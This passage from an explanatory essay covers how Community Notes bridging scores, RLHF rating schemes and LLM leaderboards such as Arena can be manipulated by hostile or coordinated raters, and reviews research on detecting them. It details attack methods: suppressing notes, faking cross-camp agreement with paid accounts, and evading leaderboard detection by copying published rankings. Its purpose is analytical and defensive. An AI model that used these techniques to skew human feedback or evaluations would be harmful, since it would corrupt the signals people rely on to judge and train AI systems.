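- The note term is the approval that generosity and sympathy don't explain. This is the bridging score.

The computer looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty that pulls every term towards zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show that if the other parts are held fixed, the note term is nearly an average:

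note term = sum of (rating − overall mean − rater term − viewpoint product) / (number of ratings + λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, which matters most for notes with few ratings. Suppose λ is 5 and every rater is politically neutral, has a typical rater term of 0.17 and marks the note helpful. Each rating then contributes 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. Five such ratings give a note term of 0.33, and ten give 0.44.

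X shows a note to the public only if its note term is above about 0.40. At that level, the predicted rating from a neutral rater of typical generosity is 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.74, about halfway between "somewhat helpful" and "helpful". X chose this cut-off, and the mathematics doesn't require it. Selvam and colleagues say that a higher cut-off would make manipulation harder but would also hide or delay good notes. The current cut-off is already strict. In data from January 2025, X was showing 7.9% of all notes, and half of the recent notes had a note term below 0.24.

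### When one camp votes a note down

Suppose the left camp's viewpoint is −0.5, the right camp's is +0.5, and everyone in the left camp marks the note helpful. Suppose also that every rater has a typical rater term, and that the note has so many ratings that the penalty hardly matters. Fitting the formula then amounts to drawing a straight line through the two camps' average ratings. The note term is the line's height midway between the camps, minus 0.34 for the overall mean and the rater term. The note's viewpoint is the line's slope, which must also stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for X to show the note.

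| Share of the right camp marking it helpful | Approval if the camps are equal in size | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.66 | 0 | Yes |
| 60% | 80% | 0.46 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 30% | 65% | 0.31 | −0.7 | No |
| 0% | 50% | 0.16 | −1.0 | No |

In this example, about half of the right camp has to approve. The sizes of the camps don't matter, because the line runs through the two camps' averages regardless of how many raters each camp has. If 90 left-wing raters all approve and 10 right-wing raters all object, the plain approval rate is 90%, but the note term is still 0.16. With 10 left-wing raters and 90 right-wing raters voting the same way, the approval rate is 10% and the note term is still 0.16.

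When a score requires agreement between opposed groups, a large hostile camp can't push it down any further than a small one can. But each camp gets a veto, since either can keep a note hidden if nearly all of its members reject the note, honestly or not. That may suit a fact-check that the public has to trust, but it would often be a bad way to rank assistants, because a small group that detested one company could hold down its score no matter how many other people liked the answers.

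The formula also offers little protection from hostility to AI-written notes when it is found in both political camps. Suppose a tenth of the raters in each camp reject every AI-written note, including the one in the second row of the table. That note's approval falls to 90% on the left and 54% on the right, and its note term drops from 0.46 to 0.38, just below the cut-off. The viewpoint product can't account for these votes, since they come from both sides. The rater terms would account for some of them if these raters rated mostly AI-written notes.

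One remedy is to give each rater a second viewpoint number, which might capture attitudes to AI. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions may instead capture writing style, tone or humour, and the rule would then require agreement between people with different tastes in jokes, for example. Goyal and colleagues add that a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of notes, which is too little data to estimate several viewpoint numbers per rater well.

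### How AI-written notes fare

X marks AI-written notes in purple text on the rating form, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a report by the team that runs Community Notes. Raters therefore know which notes are AI-written, and attribution bias can affect their ratings, though comparing truthfully labelled notes can't measure that bias.

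Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using one model to research each post and another to write the note. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. But 1.12% of the AI notes received the official status "not helpful", against 4.13% of the human notes, and the rest stayed undecided.

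Late submission explains much of the gap in notes shown. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while a human could write at once. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51, and the penalty lowers scores more when a note has few ratings. With λ at 5 again, a note whose ratings contribute 0.48 on average scores 0.44 after 51 ratings but 0.39 after 22, so X would show it only with 51 ratings.

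Li and Bakker checked this in several ways. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When they compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison is fair but small, because only 12% of the AI notes had a human note that close in time. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 to 0.18.

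The breakdown by politics is the most useful part of the study for judging bias. These are averages across notes, by the inferred viewpoint of the rater:

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

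All three groups rated the AI notes higher, despite the label. The lead was about 12 or 13 points among left-leaning and neutral raters but under 6 among right-leaning ones. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters, the lead among right-leaning raters fell to about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. The smaller lead in this group could reflect a dislike of AI, of the news outlets that the AI cited, or of the corrections themselves. For example, 7.7% of the AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of the human notes.

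Raters can also tick reasons for their verdict. Raters who criticized a note called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), but more often said the post didn't need a note (36.6% against 25.7%). Li and Bakker found that the AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. Much of the disapproval was therefore ordinary criticism, and a system that dismissed complaints about AI notes as prejudice would have discarded it.

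Some raters object to AI itself. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which its Grok model drafts and revises in response to raters' written suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) sorted about 10,000 of these suggestions in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* and found that 4.8% expressed resistance to the use of AI. Other raters may have voted down AI notes for the same reason without writing a suggestion, so the share of raters who object to AI could be higher or lower than 4.8%.

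Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of ordinary AI notes over the same period. A likely reason is that the median collaborative note had five raters, while a note effectively needs about ten ratings to be shown. The people who rated collaborative notes were also more politically polarised than other raters, which makes agreement harder to reach. Hostility to AI is unlikely to be the main cause, since ordinary AI notes did best.

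AI notes did better than human ones in these figures but worse in Li and Bakker's. The main reason is probably that the studies covered different posts. De and colleagues counted human notes on every kind of post, including many that few people saw, while the human notes in Li and Bakker's study were on posts that many users had already flagged.

### Growth, quotas and early deletion

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X shows each day grew by 86.0% between the start of September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. The figure includes both human and AI notes, and other changes over the year may have contributed, but AI writers clearly account for a lot of the growth. In June 2026, X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a shown note, 42%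 had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal.

Text labelled as AI-written can therefore win approval from both opposed groups on a large scale. The growth in approved notes doesn't prove that raters treat this text fairly, because AI writers could also raise the total by proposing far more notes.

Ratings also decide how much an AI writer may publish. X calculates a hit rate from its recent notes:

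hit rate = (notes shown − notes marked "not helpful") / all notes with enough ratings

A writer with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500 notes a day, while one with 10% may submit only 50. Suppose 20 of a writer's 100 notes are shown and none has "not helpful" status. If hostile raters keep five good notes from being shown and get five undecided ones marked "not helpful", the hit rate falls to (15 − 5) / 100 = 10%, and the writer's daily limit drops from 500 notes to 50.

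The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when a model predicts that they won't succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time. It could also let a few hostile early raters remove a good note before most people have seen it, although the model takes account of which political side the ratings come from.

Developers have started to train AI writers on the same ratings. Li and colleagues proposed training a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, then using those predictions to calculate the expected note term, which serves as the writer's reward. X has since trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to write notes that people are likely to find helpful. If hostile raters kept a certain kind of accurate note hidden for long enough, a model trained on the results might learn to stop writing notes of that kind.

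### How few bad raters can suppress good notes

Nobody knows which notes in real data are truly helpful, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters whose qualities they had set. A typical run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings. They measured the suppression rate, the share of truly helpful notes that the system failed to show.

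Even with no bad raters, the system suppressed many helpful notes when most people rated only a few notes, as is realistic. It missed 30% to 40% of the helpful notes in the best case, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. It missed only 1.3% when 2,000 people each rated all of 2,000 notes. Because sparse ratings alone can keep a good note from appearing, its absence is weak evidence of sabotage.

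Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated poor notes honestly but usually marked down helpful ones. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note they rated, the system showed only unhelpful notes. These raters had no shared target and didn't need to communicate.

Coordinated bad raters marked down only helpful notes from one political side. Suppressing all of those notes took about 20% of raters, perhaps because each bad rater now misrated only about half as many notes. Notes from the other side were unaffected. The coordinated group therefore needed more people, but the result was more useful to them because the system still seemed to work while hiding one side's best notes. The manipulation also left clearer evidence, since the share of targeted notes shown fell from about 20% to 1%. Among polarised raters who mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could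 suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

The breakdown is sudden because the system filters out raters whose verdicts match its own less than two thirds of the time. When bad raters are rare, this filter catches most of them. Once they make up about 12% of raters, they shift the system's verdicts toward their own, so they look reliable by the filter's standard.

The simulated bad raters always knew how helpful a note really was, which is an unrealistic advantage. They were also spread evenly across the system. X had more than a million raters by June 2025, so 12% would be well over 100,000 people. Suppressing one note should take far fewer, because only the people who rate that note matter.

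### X's response to faked agreement

The designers' closest thing to a reply is a paper by Selvam and colleagues, who mention the simulations without disputing them and explain that X runs other safeguards on top of the core formula. Truong and colleagues describe only the formula and the filter, so the live system may perform better than their results suggest.

Selvam and colleagues studied how one group could fake agreement between opposite camps. The system infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so the group can run accounts that appear to belong to both camps and have them rate a note the same way. Using real data, they estimated that with fewer than ten added ratings, such a group could lift over the cut-off 7.0% to 10.7% of recent notes with below-average scores (under 0.24), depending on how extreme the false viewpoints could be. For all recent notes below the cut-off, the range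 was 27.2% to 31.6%. None of the notes below −0.05, the level for "not helpful" status, could be lifted with so few ratings. The same approach can also push a shown note below the cut-off.

They put the cost at:

cost = ratings needed × accounts per rating × price of an account + ratings needed × price of a rating

Manipulating one note costs $30.50 if it takes ten ratings, each from a separate account. Phone plans for the accounts, at $3 each for a month, make up $30 of that, and labour, at $0.05 per rating, makes up the other $0.50.

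In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can also raise a note's score under this formula. This can happen when nearly all the raters come from one side and a more extreme rater from that side objects. The objection tilts the fitted line and raises it at the political centre, where there are few ratings. Counting each camp's votes separately would avoid this.

X already defends against manipulation by looking for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often, recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. This last requirement does little against accounts that pretend to be on both sides.

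After the study, X began calculating a second score using only ratings from contributors it had asked to rate the note. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. A group can no longer count on its own accounts being asked. If X asked 1% of raters, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. That would deter an angry individual, but not a government or a large company.

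Because this check can only block notes, it stops a group from faking approval but doesn't bring back a good note that a group has voted down. X could also use the requested ratings to bring back such notes, by showing a note when the people it asked clearly approve and only everyone else's ratings hold it back. Bad raters at the 12% and 20% shares in the simulations would still be a problem, since they would make up the same share of the people X asked.

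Goyal and colleagues propose a formula that gives some raters more weight. They multiply the note term by a number for each rater, which is high if the rater's verdicts, after adjusting for generosity and politics, tend to follow the quality scores calculated from everyone's ratings. On 45 million real ratings from before the 2024 US election, their version matched the current formula's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. When they added simulated coordinated raters, the targeted notes' scores moved much less than under the current formula.

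This weighting is a gentler form of account-level screening, and like X's filter, it could fail if there were enough bad raters to shift the standard. Someone who rated honestly for months and then attacked a single note would also begin the attack with a high weight.

### Rules that remove the gain from exaggerating

Bridging scores limit a camp's influence, but they don't give anyone a reason to be honest. Economists call a voting rule *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their opinion. The simplest example is the median, the middle value when the marks are put in order.

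Suppose five raters honestly score an answer 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 7.2 and the median is 7. The first rater wants a final score of 6 and can lower the mean to exactly that by giving 0 instead. The median would still be 7.

The median also limits the influence of raters who want the lowest possible score. If 10% of raters give 0 to an answer whose honest marks average 7, the mean falls to 6.3. The median moves only from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the honest marks, which often leaves the score unchanged. Controlling it completely takes half of the raters. But the median doesn't help with thumbs-up or pairwise votes, because raters can't exaggerate when they have only two options, and the median is then the majority's choice.

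Training an assistant is harder because raters care about several qualities at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be restated with one rater who cares only about accuracy and another who cares only about warmth. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A system that adds up the raters' satisfaction picks A, with a total of 1, over B, with 0.75. If the accuracy rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the system picks B. The accuracy rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the warmth rater's falls to 0.

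In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can provably make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. A strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by lying, prevents such manipulation but can also produce poor results. With *k* raters and no further assumptions, any such method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. This follows from a classic voting theorem. Under that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can ignore what nearly everybody wants.

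Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by adding assumptions and allowing raters to gain slightly from lying. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the assistant that does best in the worst case the remaining uncertainty allows. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the developer can adjust those qualities independently. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, accuracy can improve only at the expense of warmth.

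With *d* qualities, *k* raters and *n* comparisons from each rater, the guarantees are roughly:

most a rater can gain by lying ∝ √(d / n)

most the result can fall short of the best ∝ √(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

The method's shortfall has two parts, and both depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The first part comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more raters join. The second comes from estimating each rater's values separately, and it grows with the number of raters. Going from one rater to ten makes the second part ten times larger, and each rater would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to bring it back down. These are upper limits, so the actual loss could be much smaller. Even so, the method is far better suited to a panel of paid raters who each judge thousands of answers than to an app whose users press a button once or twice.

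A strategyproof rule also counts every rater's wishes as legitimate. It removes the reason to exaggerate for someone who wants a warmer or more accurate assistant, but someone who wants the company to fail can report that preference without exaggerating, and the rule counts it like any other. The median limits one such rater's influence, but it counts one person's ten accounts as ten people.

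## Telling coordinated and retaliatory raters from honest critics

Platforms also search their voting records for hostile raters, some of whom run many accounts. Platforms have to distinguish these raters from honest critics of a popular assistant, who are probably far more numerous.

### How many honest voters a filter flags

Suppose voters choose model A in 60% of its contests, and a site flags anyone who votes against A in at least 14 out of 20. An honest voter has a 40% chance of voting against A each time, so the site would flag about 650 of every 100,000 honest voters by chance.

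If another 100 hostile voters always vote against A, the site catches them all, but 87% of the people it flags are honest. With 1,000 hostile voters, that share falls to 39%. The same filter can therefore work well during a large attack but flag mostly honest voters the rest of the time.

A stricter cutoff spares honest voters but misses hostile ones who hold back. The last column of this table assumes hostile voters who vote against A 80% of the time:

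| Votes against A, out of 20 | Honest voters flagged, per 100,000 | Hostile voters caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 | 650 | 91% |
| At least 15 | 160 | 80% |
| At least 16 | 32 | 63% |
| At least 17 | 5 | 41% |

These figures overstate the filter's accuracy because they assume that every honest voter has the same 40% chance of voting against A. Suppose 5% of honest voters find A long-winded and vote against it 70% of the time, while the rest do so slightly less than 40% of the time, so the average stays the same. With the 14-vote cutoff, the site now flags about 3,400 honest voters instead of 650. Even with no hostile voters, deleting the flagged votes would increase A's lead from 70 Elo points to about 80.

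Most voters never have a record this long. Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Even a frequent voter rarely sees the same model 20 times. If a site drew 300 models equally often, a voter would have to judge about 3,000 pairs to see a given model that often. Practical tests therefore use all of a person's votes, not only those on one model.

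### Testing one voter against the crowd

Chiang and colleagues designed an early test of this kind for Arena. For each new vote, they calculate how unusual the choice is among earlier votes on the same two models:

p = (1 + earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + all earlier votes on this pair)

A vote counts as 1 if it favors the second model in the pair and 0 if it favors the first. If 20% of earlier voters chose the second model, a new vote for it gets a p of about 0.2. A vote for the first model always gets a p of 1, so the formula as published can flag a vote as unusual only if it favors the second model.

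The next step is to combine the votes into a total, which is high for someone who makes many unusual choices:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + …)

The site compares M with a cutoff at five random points in a person's first 100 votes. The points are random so that nobody can behave well just for the checks.

The test can need many votes to flag even very unusual voting. Suppose someone chooses the second model ten times in a row, each time against 80% of the crowd. A typical voter would do that about once in ten million attempts, yet M is only 32, below the cutoff of 35 at the stricter of the two settings Chiang and colleagues tried. The cutoff is calculated as if p could be any number between 0 and 1, but in this example no vote can have a p below about 0.2. After 20 such votes, M reaches 64 and passes the cutoff, which has by then risen to 60.

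Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They chose 25 abnormal users by hand, based on repetitive or meaningless prompts such as "hi" sent 100 times. The other 25 were ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter setting, the test correctly flagged 13 of the abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Most of the abnormal users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time.

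Of the 14 people flagged, 13 were abnormal, but so was half of the sample. If 1% of 100,000 voters were abnormal, the same rates would catch 520 of them and wrongly flag 3,960 others. The false-alarm rate of one in 25 is also uncertain, since a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 20%. And the 25 abnormal users seem to have been wasting time, not attacking a model, so the trial doesn't show how well the test finds hostile raters.

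*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a more sensitive test, which multiplies together the chances that an ordinary voter would have made each choice:

T = −2 × ln(chance of choice 1 × chance of choice 2 × …)

A computer simulates many honest voters and calculates T for each. The site flags a real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones have a T at least as high. In the example with an 80% majority, this test flags someone who goes against the majority in six out of ten votes, while Arena's earlier test passed someone who did so in all ten. However, the new test can also flag up to 1% of honest voters.

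### Attackers who copy the public ranking

The researchers tried the likelihood test on a simulated attacker who always voted for the target model and chose at random in every other contest. The test detected the attacker because honest voters tend to prefer the stronger model rather than choose at random. When the attacker instead followed the public ranking in the other contests, the test no longer detected the attack.

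With 129 models, the target appears in about one pair in 65. If 80% of honest voters choose the stronger model in every pair, a typical honest voter goes against the majority 13 times in 65 contests. The attacker does so at most once, so looks more ordinary than most honest voters. A site could also flag voters who agree with the majority suspiciously often, but the attacker could avoid this by choosing the weaker model a fifth of the time.

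The proposed remedy is to publish a slightly wrong ranking. The site adds random noise to the scores before releasing them, and keeps the true scores to itself. Anyone who copies the published order will then make mistakes that honest voters don't make. The site measures this with a likelihood ratio:

evidence of copying = chance of these votes under the published scores / chance under the true scores

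Suppose model B is truly 50 Elo points better than model C, but the site publishes C as 50 points better than B. Each vote for C over B multiplies the odds that the rater is copying the published ranking rather than voting honestly by 1.33, and 20 such votes in a row multiply them by 316. In the researchers' simulations, adding more noise to the published scores made attackers easier to detect but moved models further from their true places in the ranking.

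That drawback would be serious at the top of a crowded ranking. In LMArena's sample, neighbours in the top ten are about seven points apart. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points would put two neighbours in the wrong order about 40% of the time. A developer that lost first place this way could reasonably complain, as could anyone who had bet on the result.

Altering the ranking also conflicts with letting outsiders check it. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Anyone with those votes can recalculate the true scores and ignore the altered ones. Even without the released votes, an attacker could judge the other contests honestly, leaving nothing to detect in those judgments.

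Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at the effect of a person's votes instead of their agreement with the crowd. An honest voter's choices should help any given model about as often as they hurt it, but an attacker's may help the same model every time. If each vote were like a coin toss, about one honest voter in a million would help a particular model 20 times in a row. Even if a site checked each voter against 300 models, it would flag at most about 29 of 100,000 honest voters. The method should work well against someone who uses every vote to help one model. Fleisig and colleagues accept that it is much weaker against someone who manipulates only some votes or spreads them over a group.

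### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A site can also give some raters less weight without removing them. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described the classic method in 1979, using the case of doctors who disagreed about the same patients. The method first treats the majority answer as correct and estimates how often each rater is wrong. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

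Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and calls an answer good, while two others who are right 60% of the time call it bad. A simple majority vote would rate the answer bad. If "good" and "bad" were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the answer is good are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, apply a similar idea to pairwise votes. They add a number for each voter's ability, *a*, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

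P(voter k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(aₖ × (θⱼ − θᵢ)))

A voter with a high ability usually chooses the stronger model. A voter with an ability of zero chooses at random, and a voter with a negative ability tends to choose the weaker model. The computer estimates the voters' abilities and the models' strengths together.

The votes alone can't show whether a ranking is correct or reversed, because a ranking with honest voters fits the data exactly as well as the reverse ranking with voters who all choose the worse answer. When Liu and colleagues ran their method five times without correcting for this, two runs produced one order and three produced the opposite. They fixed this by requiring the voters' abilities to add up to a positive number, which in effect assumes that most voters are honest.

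The test used early Arena data with 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses. After everyone with fewer than 50 votes was removed, 42 voters and 4,321 votes remained. Up to half of these voters then had their votes reversed, randomised or turned into ties. Flagging everyone with a negative ability scored about 90% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A slightly higher cutoff raised the score to 95%.

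These simulated voters were bad in every contest. Someone who attacks one model and copies the ranking elsewhere would get a high ability, and under this formula the false votes would then count for more:

pull of a vote = voter's ability × (1 − predicted chance of that choice)

Liu and colleagues note that the single score they give each voter mainly measures agreement with other voters. A person with unusual tastes would score low for the same reason as a careless one, and the framework would warn or exclude anyone below a threshold.

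Ju and colleagues tested reliability methods on users who label chatbot messages as safe or unsafe. Half of their simulated users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, and each user labelled about ten messages. They trained a classifier on the labels and measured its errors on clean data:

| Labels used for training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Honest users only | 4% |
| Half trolls, nothing removed | 31% |
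| Suspicious users removed | 23% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 19% |
| Suspicious users and labels removed | 12% |
| Perfect removal of trolls | 8% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing single labels, because trolls were still right a fifth of the time and some honest users were removed too. The best method combined the two, but only 54% of the labels it removed came from trolling, and by these figures it must have discarded more than half of the data. When every user was honest, the combined method raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. Against trolls who submitted only difficult unsafe messages and labeled them safe, it raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

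Ju and colleagues then tried a similar method on conversations with Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality, and considering a user's other messages helped identify the bad ones. But the test covered users' messages, not their ratings of the chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* described Meta's plan to filter its future training data by user but did not show how this would work on thumbs-down ratings.

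An employer can measure reliability more directly with *golden questions*, whose answers it already knows. Ju and colleagues hid one such conversation among their paid workers' tasks and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. However, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data has no true labels and that annotators genuinely differ. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) makes a similar point about traditional quality checks, and aims to motivate annotators during the work instead of cleaning up the data afterwards.

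Golden questions would catch a careless rater more easily than a hostile one, who can answer the obvious cases correctly and cheat on the rest. An employer could make these questions more useful by including pairs in which the plainly better answer comes from a company the rater may dislike. Failing only those pairs would be much stronger evidence of a grudge than failing at random.

Some recent methods examine ratings without needing a history for each rater. *SAFER* (2025) describes several that filter suspect preference data with rules of thumb or groups of models. Its own method identifies which internal features of a reward model are affected by particular training pairs, and uses them to find labels that are wrong or unusually influential. This could help with users who rate only once, but it seems better suited to safety, where some labels are clearly wrong, than to detecting a false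 vote between two decent essays.

### Accounts that act together

A group can divide an attack so that no member has a suspicious record. Suppose 50 accounts register in the same hour from the same network, and each votes against model A in four of its five contests. One such record is weak evidence of manipulation, because about 9% of honest voters would vote against A at least that often. But together the accounts have cast 200 of their 250 votes against A. The same number of honest voters would cast about 100, and rarely more than 120.

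The site has to choose the group using something other than its members' votes. If it searched 100,000 honest voters for people who had voted against A at least four times out of five, it would find about 8,700. Their combined record would look like a huge conspiracy, but only because the site had selected them for voting that way. Registration times, shared networks and identical prompts are safer criteria.

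*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) recommends watching for sudden increases in votes for particular models, and reports that Chatbot Arena monitors users' prompts for signs of coordinated campaigns. These could be useful evidence because attackers may reuse prompts that make a model easy to recognise, although a careful group would vary them.

Another method is to look for accounts that rate the same things. Suppose each of 100,000 people rates 20 notes chosen at random from 10,000 public notes. Of the about five billion pairs of people, only one or two would have exactly five notes in common. A cluster of 50 accounts that all rated the same five notes would be very hard to explain by chance.

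Real people don't choose which notes to rate at random, however. If everyone rated 20 of the same 100 notes about the day's main story, the average pair would share four, and sharing five would be normal. So the site has to compare each pair with other people who follow the same news. The method hardly works for a private chatbot, because two users almost never rate the same answer, and the site can compare only which subjects or versions they mark down.

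Timing is weak evidence too, because many people can react to the same event without coordinating. News coverage alone could explain the surge in one-star reviews of ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon deal. A faulty update would also produce a sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings, and filtering out those ratings would hide the fault. Before discarding a burst of complaints, a company could ask a few raters who don't know about the complaints to judge the same answers. If they also find the answers bad, the complaints were probably honest, whether or not someone organised them.

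A site could instead ignore who cast each vote and discard any vote that goes against a strong prediction. This limits the damage however many accounts an attacker has, but it also discards honest votes for the side predicted to lose. If A beats B in 80% of contests and the site discards all the votes for B, A appears to win every time.

### Signs of retaliation

Retaliating sellers on eBay could be recognized by how quickly they responded to a buyer's complaint. An AI company could similarly look for low ratings that arrive soon after it refuses a request, suspends an account or raises its prices. No published study seems to have measured such retaliation against an AI assistant, so the following tests are suggestions.

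The company could compare how ratings change for affected users and for similar users who were unaffected:

possible retaliation = change in affected users' thumbs-down rate − change in other users' rate

Suppose the share of answers given a thumbs-down rises from 2% to 8% among users who have just had a request refused, and from 2% to 3% among other users. The extra five-percentage-point rise could be retaliation, but the affected users may also have repeated the request and disliked the further refusals. A blind panel could rate the later answers to check whether they were worse. If the panel finds nothing wrong with them, annoyance at the first refusal is the likelier explanation.

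Harshness towards one company is a different kind of sign. Where people rate several companies' answers, a site can subtract a rater's general strictness:

extra harshness = (rater's rejection rate for company X − crowd's rate for X) − (rater's rate for other companies − crowd's rate for them)

A rater who gives a thumbs-down to 70% of company X's answers, when the crowd does so for 40%, may just be strict. If the same rater also rejects 80% of other companies' answers when the crowd rejects 50%, they are 30 points stricter than the crowd in both cases and show no extra harshness toward X. If they are no stricter than the crowd with other companies, their extra harshness toward X is 30 points. With only 20 ratings of X, chance could account for 10 or 20 of those points.

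Both signs together are more convincing than either alone. A rater who has become tired or distressed, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, might change how they rate every company, whereas a retaliating rater should turn against one company at a particular time. But an honest customer may also change their mind about a company after a bad experience and notice faults they had previously excused.

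A rater can also be harsh towards one company because they dislike a style its models share. A site could test this by occasionally swapping the names on two answers, in votes that don't count towards the ranking. A rater who dislikes the style should still vote against the company's answer when it carries a rival's name, while one with a grudge should vote against the rival's answer instead. The test requires briefly deceiving users and collecting many votes from each person. A company that sees only the ratings in its own app can't measure extra harshness, because it has no ratings of its rivals for comparison.

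### When honest critics look like attackers

Nearly all these tests treat disagreement as a warning, which works badly when careful people disagree. Zhao and colleagues found very low agreement among four committed students who judged essays. Agreement was still low when the students compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o, ranging from about 0 to 20 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that filters based on agreement may not be workable for open-ended questions.

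A filter for hostile raters can become much less reliable when honest raters often disagree with the majority. In the earlier example, honest raters disagreed 25% of the time and hostile ones 80%, so a hostile rater was nearly 800 times as likely as an honest one to disagree on eight answers out of ten. If honest raters disagree 45% of the time, as they might on essays, a hostile rater is only 13 times as likely to have that record. If one rater in 100 is hostile, the chance that a rater with this record is hostile falls from 89% to 12%.

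The objection is strong for essays and matters of taste, but weaker for questions with checkable answers. Most disagreements among Chiang and colleagues' experts arose because the prompt had no single correct answer. A site could therefore base its accusations mainly on votes about checkable questions, such as whether a program runs. Attackers could respond by asking only for essays, but the site could then limit how much votes on essays count.

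Zhao and colleagues also see some hope in judging raters by their overall rankings of models. Raters who disagree about individual answers often agree about which models are better overall, so someone whose ranking looks random may be careless. This method requires many votes from each rater, and it doesn't help with an attacker who ranks all but one model honestly or with an honest minority that shares an unusual taste.

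One proposal is to ask voters for reasons as well, which might make careless people think or abstain. A reason helps to identify an honest critic if it names a fault in the answer that someone else can find. But an attacker can easily have a language model write a plausible reason for a vote between two essays, so the reasons would need checking.

Removing raters can change the results as much as an attack would. Ghafouri and colleagues found this when they excluded the most inconsistent raters. A site that filters its voters could publish both the filtered and unfiltered rankings. Outsiders could then see if a model gains a lot from the filter and ask whose votes the site removed.

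### Making false votes more expensive

A site can also make manipulation more expensive by limiting every account's interactions, which requires no judgement about who is hostile. In the cost model described earlier, with a lifetime limit of 100 interactions per account, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to lift a model from fifth place to first. At $3 per account, the price of a month's phone plan in the study of Community Notes, those accounts would cost about $6,200. A daily limit is much weaker against a patient attacker. At 10 interactions a day, one account can make 300 in a month, so 687 accounts would be enough, at a cost of about $2,100.

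*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the limit on votes per account on ordinary users' behaviour, for example their median number of interactions. That would be strict, since about half of honest users would reach it. A higher limit would inconvenience fewer of them but allow each false account more votes.

Requiring raters to log in with an email address, social media profile or phone number makes accounts harder to obtain. Most honest people already have one of these, so they need nothing new, although some may vote differently or leave without anonymity. The type of login matters because an attacker can create free accounts almost without limit. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* gives the example of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which requires a login from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site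 where new accounts are easy to make.

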